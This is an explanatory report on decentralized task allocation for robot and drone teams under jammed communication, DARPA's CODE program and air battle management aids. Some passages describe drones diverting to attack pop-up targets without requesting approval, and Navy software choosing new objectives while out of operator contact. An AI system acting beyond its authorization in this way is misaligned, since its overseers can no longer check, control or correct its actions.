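In the largest comparison, *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) ran 112,500 simulated missions with six methods. In each mission, four robots on a 19-by-19 grid had to visit ten known targets. Lott and Honary tested perfect communication and three kinds of loss: messages lost independently, messages lost in bursts, and signals that faded with distance. Loss rates for the first two kinds went up to 70 percent.

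The six methods fall into three groups:

- CBAA is CBBA's simpler relative, in which each robot bids for one target at a time. ACBBA and performance impact (PI) let each robot claim a list of targets. PI ranks claims by how much distance each target adds to a route.
- In hybrid information and plan consensus (HIPC), each robot predicts what its teammates will choose, plans for the group, and then exchanges plans to correct mistakes. The distributed matching-by-clone Hungarian-based algorithm (DMCHBA) relies on calculation alone and sends no bids.
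- The decentralized genetic algorithm (DGA) has each robot keep a set of complete team plans, vary and combine them, and trade improved versions with the others.

In a separate study of 4,500 trials, the robots stood still and tried to agree on a complete plan before setting off. Lott and Honary counted a plan as stable if every target had exactly one owner and the plan then stayed the same for more than ten rounds. They left out CBAA because it does not produce a complete plan. The table below gives the number of stable plans in 100 attempts and, for the moving missions with poor communication, the average length of the longest route any robot travelled.

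| Method | Stable plans, no loss | Stable plans, half of messages lost | Longest route in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBAA | not tested | not tested | 26.02 |
| ACBBA | 98 | 9 | 26.91 |
| PI | 70 | 3 | 29.05 |
| HIPC | 100 | 100 | 25.12 |
| DMCHBA | 100 | 100 | 24.78 |
| DGA | 100 | 4 | 24.49 |

ACBBA and PI often found a complete plan on the poor network but then changed it. At 50 percent loss, ACBBA found a complete plan in 35 attempts and kept it in 9 of them. DGA usually failed earlier, before the robots had a complete plan.

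DMCHBA stayed stable because its robots exchange no messages that could be lost. Each robot makes imaginary copies of every team member until there are enough to cover the targets. It then uses the Hungarian method, a standard procedure from 1955, to find the best way to match copies with targets. All four robots solve the same problem and get the same answer, and each keeps the targets matched to its own copies. This took about 5 milliseconds of computing in total, against 1.3 seconds for DGA.

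The perfect score is largely due to the design of the test. Lott and Honary gave every robot all the target positions and all four starting positions, so the robots could not disagree. In the moving missions, each robot relied on messages to learn where its teammates were and which targets they had finished, and some of those messages were lost. DMCHBA robots then made 1.7 visits per mission to targets that a teammate had already reached, compared with 1.4 for HIPC and DGA. The same weakness would appear in the valley if Aircraft 4 crashed without the other three knowing. They would each calculate correctly from the information they had and agree that its tasks still belonged to Aircraft 4.

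DGA almost never produced a stable plan at 50 percent loss, yet in the moving missions its longest route was shorter than any other method's. The robots could make progress without a settled plan because they chose new targets as they went, and disagreements only added some distance. When 40 percent of messages went missing, DGA's longest route grew from 21.9 to 24.4 steps. A wasted trip did little harm because the robots had no deadlines or fuel limits, but two aircraft that each fire their only missile at the same target cannot recover as easily.

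The rankings also depend on the simulator. In Nayak et al.'s earlier comparison of five methods (*Experimental Comparison of Decentralized Task Allocation Algorithms*, 2020), the longest route any robot travelled was generally shortest with ACBBA. In Lott and Honary's test, ACBBA finished behind HIPC and CBAA, which were also in the earlier comparison. Their simulator also exempted one kind of message from loss, the collision warnings robots send before moving into a cell, but jamming would affect those too.

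### How many tasks to claim at once

Engineers have to decide how many targets a bundle may hold. With long bundles, an aircraft can visit neighbouring targets in one efficient trip. Lott and Honary (2026) varied the limit from 1 to 12 targets in *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*, using four robots and 300 layouts of ten targets each.

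When every message arrived, raising the bundle limit from 1 task to 12 saved fuel by cutting the team's total distance by 19 percent with ACBBA, 23 percent with PI and 32 percent with HIPC. But the job took longer to finish, because a few robots did most of the work and the longest single route grew by 46, 94 and 68 percent respectively.

When 25 percent of messages were lost, the bundle limit that gave the shortest total distance fell from 12 to 2 for both ACBBA and PI. Robots with a limit of 12 travelled 14 percent further with ACBBA and 7 percent further with PI than robots with a limit of 2, and they finished later. The researchers' explanation is that a robot holding more claims has more that can go out of date when a message is lost. CBBA's release rule may make this worse, because losing one early task can force a robot to release many later ones. HIPC still did best with long bundles,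 probably because each robot reconstructs much of the plan by itself.

Researchers commonly tune a team's software on a good network before a mission. For ACBBA and PI, the setting that saved the most fuel under those conditions was worse on both measures when a quarter of the messages were lost. The study's main comparison covered only one level of random loss, so engineers can't use it to choose a limit for a particular jammer.

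### Allocating in flight

Many of these methods assume that the team agrees before it flies. If radios reach only a short distance, the aircraft may have to fly before they can communicate. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *CC-OPI*, simulated drones that deliver medicine and food after a disaster, with a deadline for each delivery. In the main setting, 10 drones had 30 deliveries to make across a 10-kilometre square, and their radios reached 250 metres. Most drones were out of radio contact most of the time, with about 15 meetings between pairs of drones per mission, typically lasting 12 seconds each.

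With every drone in contact, drones using CBBA completed 82 percent of the deliveries they could possibly make in time. When they had to plan before take-off using their short-range radios, that fell to 59 percent. They usually started out of range of one another, so each planned alone and several chose the same deliveries. Running CBBA again during flight, whenever drones met or finished a task, raised the figure to 71 percent.

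But under CBBA, tasks changed owner in flight a median of 660 times per mission, partly because a drone that lost one task also had to release its later ones. A drone could be close to its destination when a neighbour with a slightly better bid took the task. Dropping 10 percent of the messages at random even improved CBBA slightly, because it interrupted some of this reassignment.

Liu and Zhang's own method, CC-OPI, completed 79 percent. It changes PI in three main ways. First, it penalises tasks far from a drone's launch point, which keeps each drone roughly in its own area even when it receives no messages from the others. Second, a drone keeps a task it is serving or is within about 50 metres of, whatever the other drones bid. Third, the method removes the distance penalty when an unclaimed task nears its deadline, so a drone from another area may take it. Drones also pass on lists of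 finished tasks whenever they meet. Dropping half of all messages made no measurable difference to the completion rate, although it added about 7.5 kilometres of wasted flying across the team.

Liu and Zhang also tested a simple geographic division, which assigned each delivery to the suitable drone that started nearest to it. The drones told each other which tasks were finished and could take over neglected urgent ones, but they never bid. They completed 72 percent of deliveries, about the same as CBBA, which bids in flight. Careful negotiation added another 7 percentage points and saved about 33 kilometres of redundant travel. For a military team expecting heavy jamming, dividing the map before take-off would provide much of the benefit with fewer transmissions.

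No method can settle a conflict between groups that never regain contact. Two drones in separate groups may both have the same task. In Liu and Zhang's simulation, the second to arrive sees that the first is already there and leaves, which works for delivering food. The simulation also made the problem easier by assuming that every drone knew all the original tasks from the start, had unlimited endurance and never crashed.

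Pujol-Gonzalez and colleagues avoid duplicate claims by giving each task one owner at a time. A human operator hands a request to a single drone within range, and only that drone may pass it to another. Drones far apart therefore cannot both claim the task, even if they never communicate. Drones with no tasks fly back towards an operator, so they end up carrying new requests to distant teammates. The researchers report service times 6 to 16 percent shorter than with the best earlier methods. In war, if the enemy shoots down the owner, its tasks are lost unless another drone or an operator holds a copy and knows when to use it.

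### What the scores leave out

All these experiments measure how well a team completes tasks whose values were set in advance. Lott and Honary give their ten targets equal value and count only distance. Aznar and colleagues score a task mainly by how near it is. Liu and Zhang add deadlines, but their measure of success counts a box of medicine the same as a box of food. Simple scores make it easier to compare methods, but a military planner must decide how many trucks are worth one radar and how quickly each loses value.

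Engineers also make decisions that look technical but affect tactics, such as whether the team should minimise total distance or finishing time. When Lott and Honary set HIPC to save total distance, a few robots completed most of the targets. In combat, losing the busiest aircraft could then wreck most of the plan. Liu and Zhang's results were sensitive to how long before its deadline a task becomes an emergency, a threshold that a commander might never see. Raising it from 700 to 1,500 seconds cut completed deliveries from about 80 to 74 percent, because drones left their own areas too readily.

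Scores can also be wrong when aircraft have different information. If the radar at target 1 in the two-target auction has driven away and only A has seen the empty site, A's score for target 1 drops from 9 to 0 while B's stays at 8. A then bids 7 for target 2 and B wins target 1 with 8. The total score is 15, the best in the original example, but the team will gain only 7 because B is flying to an empty site. The assignment is still free of conflicts, as Choi and colleagues proved it would be even when aircraft disagree about the facts. The aircraft exchange only lists of bids and winners, so B won't learn what A saw unless designers add a separate message for it.

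Some tasks are also worth more together than apart. When two aircraft locate a radar by taking bearings on it, the second bearing is worth more once someone has taken the first, contrary to the idea of diminishing gains. Researchers have built variants of CBBA for such interdependent tasks, as Sao and colleagues note, but a planner still has to identify the dependency beforehand.

New tasks raise a similar problem. Liu and Zhang added up to ten deliveries during a mission. The drones took them on, and their completion rate for the original deliveries fell by 1.8 percentage points. But the simulation sent each new delivery and its deadline to every drone at once. A jammed team that finds an unexpected vehicle has to look up its value by type, which works only if planners listed that type before take-off.

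One response is to keep a person in the negotiation. DARPA planned to do this when CODE's aircraft negotiated assignments, and later decision aids for air battle managers also keep a person involved. While the control link works, a supervisor can spot a strange proposal or change a score in seconds. Once the link fails, the aircraft keep bidding with the last scores they received.

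## DARPA's CODE program, 2014 to 2019

CODE, short for Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment, was DARPA's attempt to fly a negotiating team of this kind. DARPA invited proposals in April 2014 and passed the software to the Navy in 2019. In the last tests, small propeller drones and simulated aircraft kept finding and attacking simulated targets after losing contact with their commander. This seems to conflict with DARPA's original description, in which a person would approve or reject whatever the team proposed.

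### One commander for six aircraft

In *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015), DARPA aimed to let one person command six or more aircraft at once. Six Reapers flown in the usual way need twelve people at the controls, so CODE would need far fewer operators. Other savings would be smaller, since six aircraft need the same fuel and repairs whoever commands them. In 2011 the US Air Force estimated that each Predator in operation needed about 168 people, each Reaper about 180, and each Global Hawk, a larger surveillance drone, some 300, according to Wilson's *Autonomous Technology Cometh* (2018). Only two people controlled a Predator at any one time. The rest presumably included relief crews, mechanics and the analysts who watched the video.

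*Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2015), a DARPA notice inviting companies to two technical meetings, listed other weaknesses besides crew size. Drones depended on their operators, and missiles could not adapt when the situation changed. Aircraft close to the enemy worked alone and relied on distant systems for navigation, targeting and communications, even when another aircraft nearby could have helped. DARPA counted cruise missiles and decoys as unmanned aircraft, which makes losing contact a harder problem than it was for the Predator, because a cruise missile cannot circle for an hour or fly home and land.

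DARPA judged that using the usual methods to make existing aircraft harder to shoot down would be expensive or impossible. It proposed instead to write software that the armed forces could add to aircraft they already owned. It planned to spend $54.3 million in three phases, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014). That would have bought about four Reapers at $14 million each, the price given in Tucker's *The US Military Is Building Gangs of Autonomous Flying War Bots* (2015).

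Phase 1 covered design and simulation, Phase 2 covered the first flights, and Phase 3 covered a complete mission. DARPA chose Lockheed Martin and Raytheon to lead separate teams in Phase 2, with six smaller companies supporting them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Keeps CODEing*, Lockheed Martin's share was $7.4 million, about half the money planned for that phase.

### What the aircraft would do for each other

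Each aircraft was to keep checking its own condition and surroundings, share what it found, and negotiate with the others over who did what. The aircraft would then jointly recommend an action to the mission commander, who could approve it, reject it or tell them to collect more data. DARPA did not name the negotiating algorithm in its announcements, so it is unclear whether CODE used an auction like CBBA.

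Aircraft with different equipment could work together. One with a long-range sensor could locate a target and guide a simpler one until its own sensor detected the target. An aircraft whose position was still known could help another that had lost satellite navigation, for example by measuring the distance between them by radio. Several could also arrive together, giving the enemy's defences more targets than they could handle.

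DARPA argued that a mixed team would be less fragile than a single expensive drone with every sensor aboard, because losing that drone could end the mission. The argument depends on how planners distribute equipment among the aircraft. If only Aircraft 4 in the valley carries an infrared camera, its crash leaves the other three without one, however well they divide its tasks.

Working together could also help the aircraft identify targets, because they could look at the same vehicle from different sides or with different kinds of sensor. If each of two sensors mistakes one truck in ten for a missile launcher, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same truck only one time in a hundred. But a decoy built to look like a launcher may well fool both sensors. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes this cooperation as a way to compensate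 for target-recognition software that had historically been too poor to trust with attacks.

According to the technical requirements that Scharre quotes, companies had to assume that the link back to the commander would carry no more than 50 kilobits per second, about the speed of a dial-up modem in 1997. Reapers, by contrast, send continuous high-definition video. Scharre calculates that the link could send a still picture of 10 to 20 kilobytes, enough for an untrained person to recognise a military vehicle, every two to three seconds.

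Messages between aircraft can be smaller still. A report with the time, the sender's position, the direction of a radar signal and a confidence level might take 40 bytes, so the same capacity would carry about 150 of them a second. The aircraft therefore had to do most of the analysis on board and transmit conclusions. Scientific Systems, one of the six supporting companies, wrote software that did this. Its report, *Active Collaborative Automatic Target Recognition (ACA)* (2020), does not mention CODE by name, but describes drones that search together and send the operator only short, high-priority clips. Raytheon and the government tested the software live, and Scientific Systems had demonstrated it with up to 30 real and simulated drones, the same number as in CODE's largest test.

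### The commander's screen

In *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air Systems* (2016), DARPA explained how one person might direct many aircraft. The commander could circle some aircraft on a map and say "This is Group 1," then circle an area and tell Group 1 to search it. The software would form the group, divide the area among its members, and reassign their old tasks to the remaining aircraft. It would also show how the change might affect the mission's other objectives, since a busy commander could easily overlook those effects.

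Scharre describes a May 2016 video of the interface in which a commander controls four groups of two to four aircraft, named Aces, Badger, Cobra and Disco. The commander draws a box on the map and orders Disco Group to search for and destroy all anti-aircraft artillery inside it. When the aircraft find an object, they propose an identification for the commander to confirm. Confirming it does not authorise an attack. A few seconds later, the group presents a plan to strike a target it has identified, with 90 percent confidence, as an SA-12 air-defence missile system. The plan includes a photograph and a diagram of the likely damage, which shows a hospital just outside the damaged area. The commander examines the plan and approves it by clicking "Yes."

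The commander here makes at least three decisions: where to look, what the aircraft have found, and whether to attack it. The last two matter because the software can be wrong. If its 90 percent figure is accurate, one in ten targets presented at that level will be something else, and the photograph gives the commander a chance to notice. The commander can also decide against a strike so close to a hospital, even if the calculated damage stops short of it. Nobody can make either check once the link fails.

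### Objectives, rules and plays

According to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018), aircraft that lost contact "retained mission plan intent" and could therefore pursue their objectives without live human direction. DARPA did not define the phrase, which resembles commander's intent, the short statement of purpose that armies give to subordinates. DARPA's descriptions of the program suggest that the aircraft carried three kinds of instruction.

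The first was a set of objectives from the mission commander, such as a target to attack or an area to search. Unlike the Predator's stored route, an objective stays useful when the plan for reaching it fails. If Aircraft 4 crashes in the valley, the other three still have the objective of searching all of it and can divide Aircraft 4's strip among themselves.

DARPA wrote repeatedly that the aircraft would find and engage targets "under established rules of engagement", the orders that govern when and against whom force may be used. A person interprets such orders with judgment, but software needs them as conditions it can check, which might include a list of permitted target types, a boundary, a minimum confidence and a minimum distance from any hospital on the map. DARPA did not explain in its announcements how engineers translated the orders into such conditions.

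Finally, the aircraft used what J.C. Ledé, who ran CODE for most of its duration, called "play-based tactics" in DARPA's (2019) account of the final tests. He said this approach made it relatively easy to create new tactics from one mission to the next. During the first phase, the Lockheed Martin and Raytheon teams had selected about 20 autonomous behaviours. Plays probably combined such behaviours, so that "search this area", "take a bearing on that signal" and "relay messages" could together make a play for hunting a radar.

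Plays suit a commander who has to trust a team of aircraft while out of contact, because the commander can rehearse a play, know roughly what it will look like, and forbid it for a particular mission. But a play works only as well as its trigger. If the enemy had put a cheap transmitter in the side valley as a lure, the aircraft would have started their radar-hunting play unless someone had written a check for that trick.

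None of the three kinds of instruction includes the reason for the mission, such as protecting the transport aircraft in the valley example. "Mission plan intent" is therefore a fairly accurate phrase, if the stress is on "plan". The aircraft kept what the plan was supposed to achieve, which is more than a route but less than the purpose a human subordinate would know.

### Approval when the commander is out of reach

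Most public descriptions of CODE include a person in the decision to attack. Tucker reported in 2015 that the drones DARPA had in mind would not fire on human targets without a person's approval. Wilson described a supervisor approving the team's actions from hundreds or even thousands of miles away. Neither account explains what the team should do if the supervisor does not answer.

When the software in the 2016 interface had a new plan, it either carried out the plan directly or waited for the commander's approval, which DARPA said depended on "pre-set mission rules". Planners could therefore choose before the flight whether approval was required. DARPA mentioned this while discussing how the software displayed changes of plan, and did not say whether the same setting applied to weapons.

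Other material suggests that CODE's software could attack a new target without asking for permission. Scharre compares the interface video, which shows a person giving approval, with a second video from the same program. In the second, a person selects an air-defence missile site as the target and launches two teams against it. On the way, the software detects what the video labels a "critical pop-up target", an important target not known at launch. Team A diverts to attack it without asking for permission, while Team B continues to the original site. A human commander is supervising and could intervene.

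DARPA told companies to give the mission commander enough targeting information to exercise the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that Pentagon policy has required since 2012. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, points out that it does not prohibit autonomous weapons. He concludes that CODE was not necessarily meant to produce such weapons but appeared to allow drones to attack pop-up threats on their own if jamming cut off their communications.

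Bradford Tousley, who headed the DARPA office responsible for CODE, told Scharre that the final decision rests "with humans, period". He said the rules of engagement would determine whether a person had to authorise every target. In an intense war against an equal opponent, he said, the rules might be looser, and commanders would rely on the autonomy already built in. Tousley saw DARPA's job as showing that a capability could exist, and left it to commanders and policymakers to decide how to use it.

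At Yuma in 2018, the human mission commander probably approved attacks in advance. The commander gave the aircraft their objectives, and the aircraft then engaged both planned and pop-up targets in scenarios without communications or GPS. For the planned targets, choosing the objective could serve as approval. Nobody could have approved the pop-up targets individually before take-off, so the aircraft must have followed a rule covering that type of target, unless the commander approved some of them while the link was working. That is possible because DARPA said communications were denied for "extended periods", which need not mean throughout. DARPA has not published a timeline showing which attacks took place while communications were denied.

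Tousley expected such windows of contact. He argued that jamming would not be everywhere all the time, and that two missiles communicating across 300 metres are much harder to jam than a 1,000-mile link. DARPA's drawings showed relay drones connecting the team to a crewed aircraft further back. A low-bandwidth link like this could keep a person involved for some targets. At 50 kilobits per second, a ten-second window would carry three to six small pictures, and the person's replies would take almost no capacity.

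DARPA built CODE for "highly mobile" targets. A commander can look at a picture of a fixed missile site and reply in the next communications window ten minutes later, but a truck-mounted radar could have driven off by then. Aircraft that wait for a reply may lose most of the targets the program was designed to catch, while attacking without one requires the commander's rule to be right for every vehicle they might find. A rule can prevent an attack near a hospital marked on the map, but it will miss a field hospital set up that morning unless the software can recognise one.

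The Pentagon had not settled whether it would allow a real weapon to attack without approval. As Scharre explains the 2012 directive, familiar types such as homing munitions and supervised defensive systems needed no special permission, but a weapon that used autonomy in a new way needed review by senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. DARPA's experiments came before either review. They also used simulated targets, so the experimenters could let the software attack without approval at no risk to anyone.

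### China Lake and Yuma

DARPA's three rounds of flight tests all used the RQ-23 Tigershark, a small propeller drone, as a stand-in for larger aircraft.

| Test | Real aircraft | Simulated aircraft | Amount of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Lake, California, phase 2 | one or two planned | several planned | "numerous" flights |
| Yuma, Arizona, late 2018 | up to 6 | up to 24 | three weeks, on the ground and in flight |
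| Yuma, February 2019 | 6 | up to 14 | four demonstration runs |

At China Lake, the teams led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon flew Tigersharks, using CODE equipment that could control each aircraft's direction, altitude, speed and sensors. According to DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018), the flights validated the system for running tests and the software's open architecture, whose common connections let engineers add parts from different companies. Ledé said they had exceeded their goals for this infrastructure and had shown "promising progress" towards collaboration. The flights therefore mostly checked that the software could fly an aircraft and work with the test equipment. DARPA then chose Raytheon alone to finish the program.

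The late 2018 tests at Yuma Proving Ground, an Army range, were much more ambitious. The aircraft acted as a strike force searching for targets behind an integrated air defence system, in which radars and missile launchers share information. The White Force Network, a system from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, simulated the defences and their effects. For example, it presumably informed the software when a simulated missile had destroyed one of the aircraft. The aircraft began under the commander's supervision, then had to navigate, search, locate targets and engage them while communications and GPS were degraded or unavailable.

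According to DARPA, the aircraft shared information efficiently, divided objectives and reacted together to unexpected threats while exchanging few messages. Engineers also showed that they could add algorithms from other companies to the software. Scott Wierzbanowski, who had taken over the program from Ledé, called the behaviours "building blocks" for an autonomous team, which suggests that the system was not yet finished.

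In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six Tigersharks took off one by one while a crew in a small operations centre followed them and the simulated aircraft on a map. Over four runs, the crew switched on various virtual targets, threats and countermeasures to test how well the team of aircraft responded. DARPA reported that the aircraft "successfully carried out mission objectives" without communications or GPS.

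DARPA promised in 2016 that the third phase would set the team of aircraft against an "active, unpredictable adversary". The crew at Yuma could surprise the aircraft by choosing when a threat appeared, but DARPA's accounts of the two tests there do not mention a human opponent who watched the team, worked out which signal made it divert, and used that signal against it.

### Slow aircraft and simulated enemies

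Each Tigershark had about one-tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA intended the software for. DARPA argued that the results still applied to larger aircraft because the engineers had scaled the simulated threats to match. Ledé added that the software moved easily between vehicles and could run on a crewed aircraft or a ground vehicle.

A test of teamwork depends more on how much time the software has to negotiate and replan than on how fast the aircraft fly. If the engineers shrank the distances as well as the threats, the software had about as much time as it would on a fast jet, because an aircraft covering 10 kilometres at 80 kilometres per hour takes seven and a half minutes, the same as one covering 100 kilometres at 800.

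Other features of flight do not shrink in proportion. An aircraft banked at 30 degrees takes about 12 seconds to reverse direction at 80 kilometres per hour and about two minutes at 800. A Tigershark can turn almost at once towards a new task behind it, while a jet may take too long to turn for the task to be worthwhile. Unless engineers made the Tigersharks turn artificially slowly, the tests understated the time lost when plans change. Radio links are also easier to maintain over one-tenth of the distance, because the signal arrives a hundred times stronger.

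In the larger Yuma test, up to four-fifths of the team was simulated. As in other mixed tests, the results are therefore better evidence about dividing tasks than about finding targets, because camouflage has no effect on a target that is only a set of coordinates. DARPA did not say whether it denied communications by jamming real radios or by blocking messages in software.

The largest gap is that DARPA published no success rates for any of the tests. An outsider cannot tell how many targets the aircraft found or missed, how often two aircraft attacked the same target, or whether any attacked the wrong thing. DARPA also gave no comparison with aircraft flying fixed plans through the same scenarios, which would show how much the collaboration helped.

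Even if all four runs in February 2019 were flawless, they would be weak evidence of reliability. A team that failed half the time would still succeed in all four runs one time in sixteen. The three weeks of tests in 2018 presumably produced far more data, but DARPA released only a summary.

Tousley had told Scharre that testing was his main worry about autonomous systems. He accepted that a swarm able to carry out a mission might also carry it out against the wrong target. Commanders would not use such a system unless they trusted it, and he thought earning that trust might require millions of simulated missions. He feared that the technology would advance faster than engineers' ability to test it. CODE's flights demonstrated that the system could do certain things, but a few weeks of flying could not establish how often it would do something else, which was what worried Tousley.

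### The software after 2019

DARPA arranged for Naval Air Systems Command, which buys and supports the US Navy's aircraft, to take over the CODE software when the program ended. Because the government owned the software, it could give other companies access without paying Raytheon for it again. The Navy had already built a repository of the algorithms and a laboratory for working on them. Stephen Kracinovich, who directed autonomy strategy at the Navy's aircraft warfare centre, offered the software and the laboratory's tools to the whole Defense Department.

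In October 2020, General Atomics, the maker of the Predator, used CODE to fly its jet-powered Avenger drone for more than two hours without a pilot's input, according to *GA-ASI Demonstrates Government-Supplied Code Autonomy Engine* (2020). An operator set the objectives on a small commercial computer, and the software coordinated the Avenger and five simulated aircraft in a search for other aircraft.

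This flight partly answered the objection about Tigersharks by showing that CODE could run on a jet. It also supported Ledé's claim that engineers could add new tactics, because General Atomics had to write air-search behaviours for software designed for targets on land and sea. But only one real aircraft flew, so the test could not show how real jets would coordinate their turns or keep their radio links. General Atomics did not report cutting off the operator, which had been the point of the original program.

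CODE had a smaller role in a flight on 12 September 2022, when an Avenger flew for close to 30 minutes under a policy trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method. The policy steered it to chase or avoid other aircraft, using data from an infrared sensor. According to General Atomics' *Live Fused Tracks for Lockheed Martin Embedded IRST Dynamically Updated Flight Path* (2022), the CODE engine helped the policy and the sensor exchange data.

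General Atomics used CODE similarly in two more tests that year. In November, an Avenger flew with three crewed aircraft and five simulated Avengers, and the CODE engine helped connect the infrared sensor to the software controlling the drone, according to *GA-ASI Flies Autonomous Collaboration Using Avenger UAS* (2022). In December, the engine linked three trained policies to the simulated part of the test, according to *GA-ASI Flies Multiple Missions Using Artificially Intelligent Pilots* (2023). One policy flew the real aircraft past threats, another had a real and a simulated Avenger chase a target together, and a third chose among courses of action. Operators selected the policy during flight.

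CODE was originally the software that decided what a team of aircraft should do. In these flights, trained policies made many of those decisions, and General Atomics credited CODE mainly with passing information between the policies and the rest of the system. CODE's open architecture, which DARPA had treated as a way to get collaboration into service, seems to have been at least as useful to the company as the collaboration itself.

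The companies that had worked on CODE also developed their own products. Scientific Systems received up to $3.5 million from Raytheon to put its target-recognition software on Raytheon's small Coyote drone for another DARPA program. It also sold three licences for related behaviours, worth $100,000. In November 2023 the company flew its own collaborative software on an Avenger in simulated air-defence missions.

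By February 2026, the Air Force and General Atomics were testing the government's Autonomy Start Kit software on the Avenger, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Autonomy at USAF Exercise Using IR Sensing* (2026). The Avenger was standing in for a Collaborative Combat Aircraft. It is unclear whether the kit contains any of CODE's algorithms.

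## Decision aids for air battle managers, 2014 to 2026

Air battle managers direct much larger forces than the small drone teams that one person could direct with CODE, and pilots still fly most of the aircraft. The managers track friendly and enemy aircraft, send fighters towards targets and arrange refuelling. Some follow the battle as it happens from radar aircraft such as the Navy's E-2D Hawkeye. Others work in air operations centres, where up to about 2,000 people plan and monitor flights across a whole region.

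Since 2014, DARPA and the US Air Force have funded software to help air battle managers plan faster and cope when their communications fail. These tools turn a commander's priorities into tasks, including tasks for aircraft that may soon lose contact.

### When the command aircraft loses contact

If an enemy jams a radar aircraft's radios, fighter pilots can still use their own sensors, but each sees only part of the battle. Two pairs of fighters may chase the same intruder while another gets through, and a drone that takes its orders by satellite may fly home when the pilots need it. Jarrod Kallberg of the defence company BAE Systems, quoted in C4ISRNET's *Comms down don't give up* (2018), said that crews often have to abandon the mission.

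DARPA launched the Distributed Battle Management program (DBM; DARPA, 2014) in February 2014, two months before it invited proposals for CODE. DARPA wanted planning algorithms that did not assume everyone could communicate, as many existing ones did. According to DARPA's *Distributed Battle Management*, the software would run on each aircraft's computers, so a crew that lost contact would still have its planning tools.

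Defense Media Network's *Distributed Battle Management* describes a small air battle that DARPA used to illustrate the idea. An E-2D, two F-35 fighters and a drone with an infrared sensor face an enemy who is jamming the E-2D's radar, the data links between aircraft and the satellite link to the drone. The drone's software keeps it close enough to communicate with the others but away from enemy fighters. The drone detects two enemy fighters approaching, and software on the E-2D uses its reports to locate and identify them. The E-2D's software then lists combinations of aircraft and weapons, with each one's likelihood of success, risk and effect on the rest of the mission. The battle manager picks the two F-35s. One fires a missile and the other takes over guiding it.

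The plan works only if the jamming is incomplete, because if the drone's reports never reached the E-2D, the battle manager would have no targets to assign, however good the software was. DBM was therefore mainly an attempt to make better use of a weak network.

### A shared picture over a poor network

BAE Systems wrote two of the main programs. One, CONSENSUS, combines raw data from several aircraft's sensors into a single picture of the battle. It also tracks which links are working, ranks messages by importance and looks for another route when two aircraft cannot communicate directly.

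The ranking matters most when the network can carry only a fraction of what the sensors collect. Suppose an aircraft has 100 reports but can send only ten. A report of a newly detected fighter heading for a tanker should go first. An update on an airliner that has flown straight for ten minutes can wait, because everyone can predict its position.

*Multi-Level Human-Autonomy Teams for Distributed Mission Management* (Voshell, Tittle and Roth, 2016), a concept paper partly funded by DARPA through DBM, proposed distributing information according to its value to the mission. The commander's priorities would then affect what pilots see as well as what they do. If planners gave trucks a low value and a sensor mistook a truck-mounted radar for an ordinary truck, the report might stay at the back of the queue.

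### Who does what, and who may approve it

The second BAE program, ARMS, plans searches for and attacks on air and ground targets. The planning tools match weapons and sensors to targets and plan routes. DARPA's program manager, Craig Lawrence, said they also handled details such as the drones' sensor schedules. This left the pilots less to arrange while flying their own aircraft.

Voshell and colleagues described how authority could shift within such a team. A battle manager might let a fighter pilot group drones for a particular task, within the commander's intent and the manager's own authority. If the team leader lost contact or was shot down, another person could take over. This addresses lost link by putting a supervisor closer to the drones, with a connection that is harder to jam.

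It also leaves a person available to approve attacks. Kallberg said that a drone would not have authority to release a weapon "without someone checking and saying that's okay", although the software could recommend when and how to shoot. This rule is stricter than the one in CODE's second video, where a team diverted to attack a new target without requesting approval.

The Navy's Tactical Battle Manager gives drones more freedom. An operator in the lead aircraft sets the team's objectives, but according to the U.S. Navy, the software on each drone can choose new ones if something unexpected happens while the operator is out of reach. This is closer to how a human subordinate acts on commander's intent, but it also means the operator cannot know a drone's objectives once contact ends.

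### Flight tests from 2018 to 2019

DBM's first flight test lasted 11 days and included seven live flights. According to BAE Systems (2018), some runs mixed real and simulated aircraft and others were entirely simulated. The company said the software kept a shared picture and coordinated objectives across teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft with poor communications. Its partners, DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, called the test a success. None of the three published how much of the shared picture survived, how often the aircraft duplicated a task, or how pilots managed the same problems without the software.

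Test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California also flew Learjets together with ground simulators. Osborn reports in *Air Force to Fly F-15s, F-22s & F-35s Controlling Attack Drones* that engineers had connected the autonomy hardware directly to the Learjet's flight controls, so the jet was probably standing in for a drone. The tests were meant to show that a pilot could direct drones from the cockpit of an older fighter, such as an F-15, over an ordinary data link.

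The program's final demonstration, in April 2019, was a strike on ground targets. Two fighter pilots planned it with up to 14 uncrewed vehicles while fighting several enemy aircraft, according to BAE Systems' *Distributed Battle Management (DBM) program successfully concludes* (2020). That is up to seven vehicles per pilot, slightly more than the minimum of six that DARPA had set for a CODE commander, who did not also have to fly an aircraft. BAE Systems did not say how many of the 14 were real or how many targets the team hit.

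In May 2016 Lockheed Martin won a $16.2 million contract to build the integrated system for the second phase of DBM, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to design full-up prototype decision aids* (2016). But its best-known flights from this period, at China Lake in 2018, belonged to another DARPA program, SoSITE. Lockheed Martin (2018) reported that the flights showed a ground station and several aircraft exchanging data through new connecting software. They tested whether systems could communicate, not how to decide who should do what.

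The armed forces did not field DBM as a complete system when the program ended. BAE Systems reused parts of it, including the software that decides which information to send, in other military research programs.

### Entering priorities and seeing reasons

A battle manager can give software guidance in several ways, and which one they use can change the software's advice. Suppose enemy fighters are approaching and the software finds two responses. Sending four fighters has a 90 percent chance of stopping them and a 10 percent chance of losing a pilot, and it delays a planned strike by 10 minutes. Sending armed drones with one fighter behind them has a 70 percent chance of stopping them and a 2 percent chance of losing the pilot, and it doesn't delay the strike.

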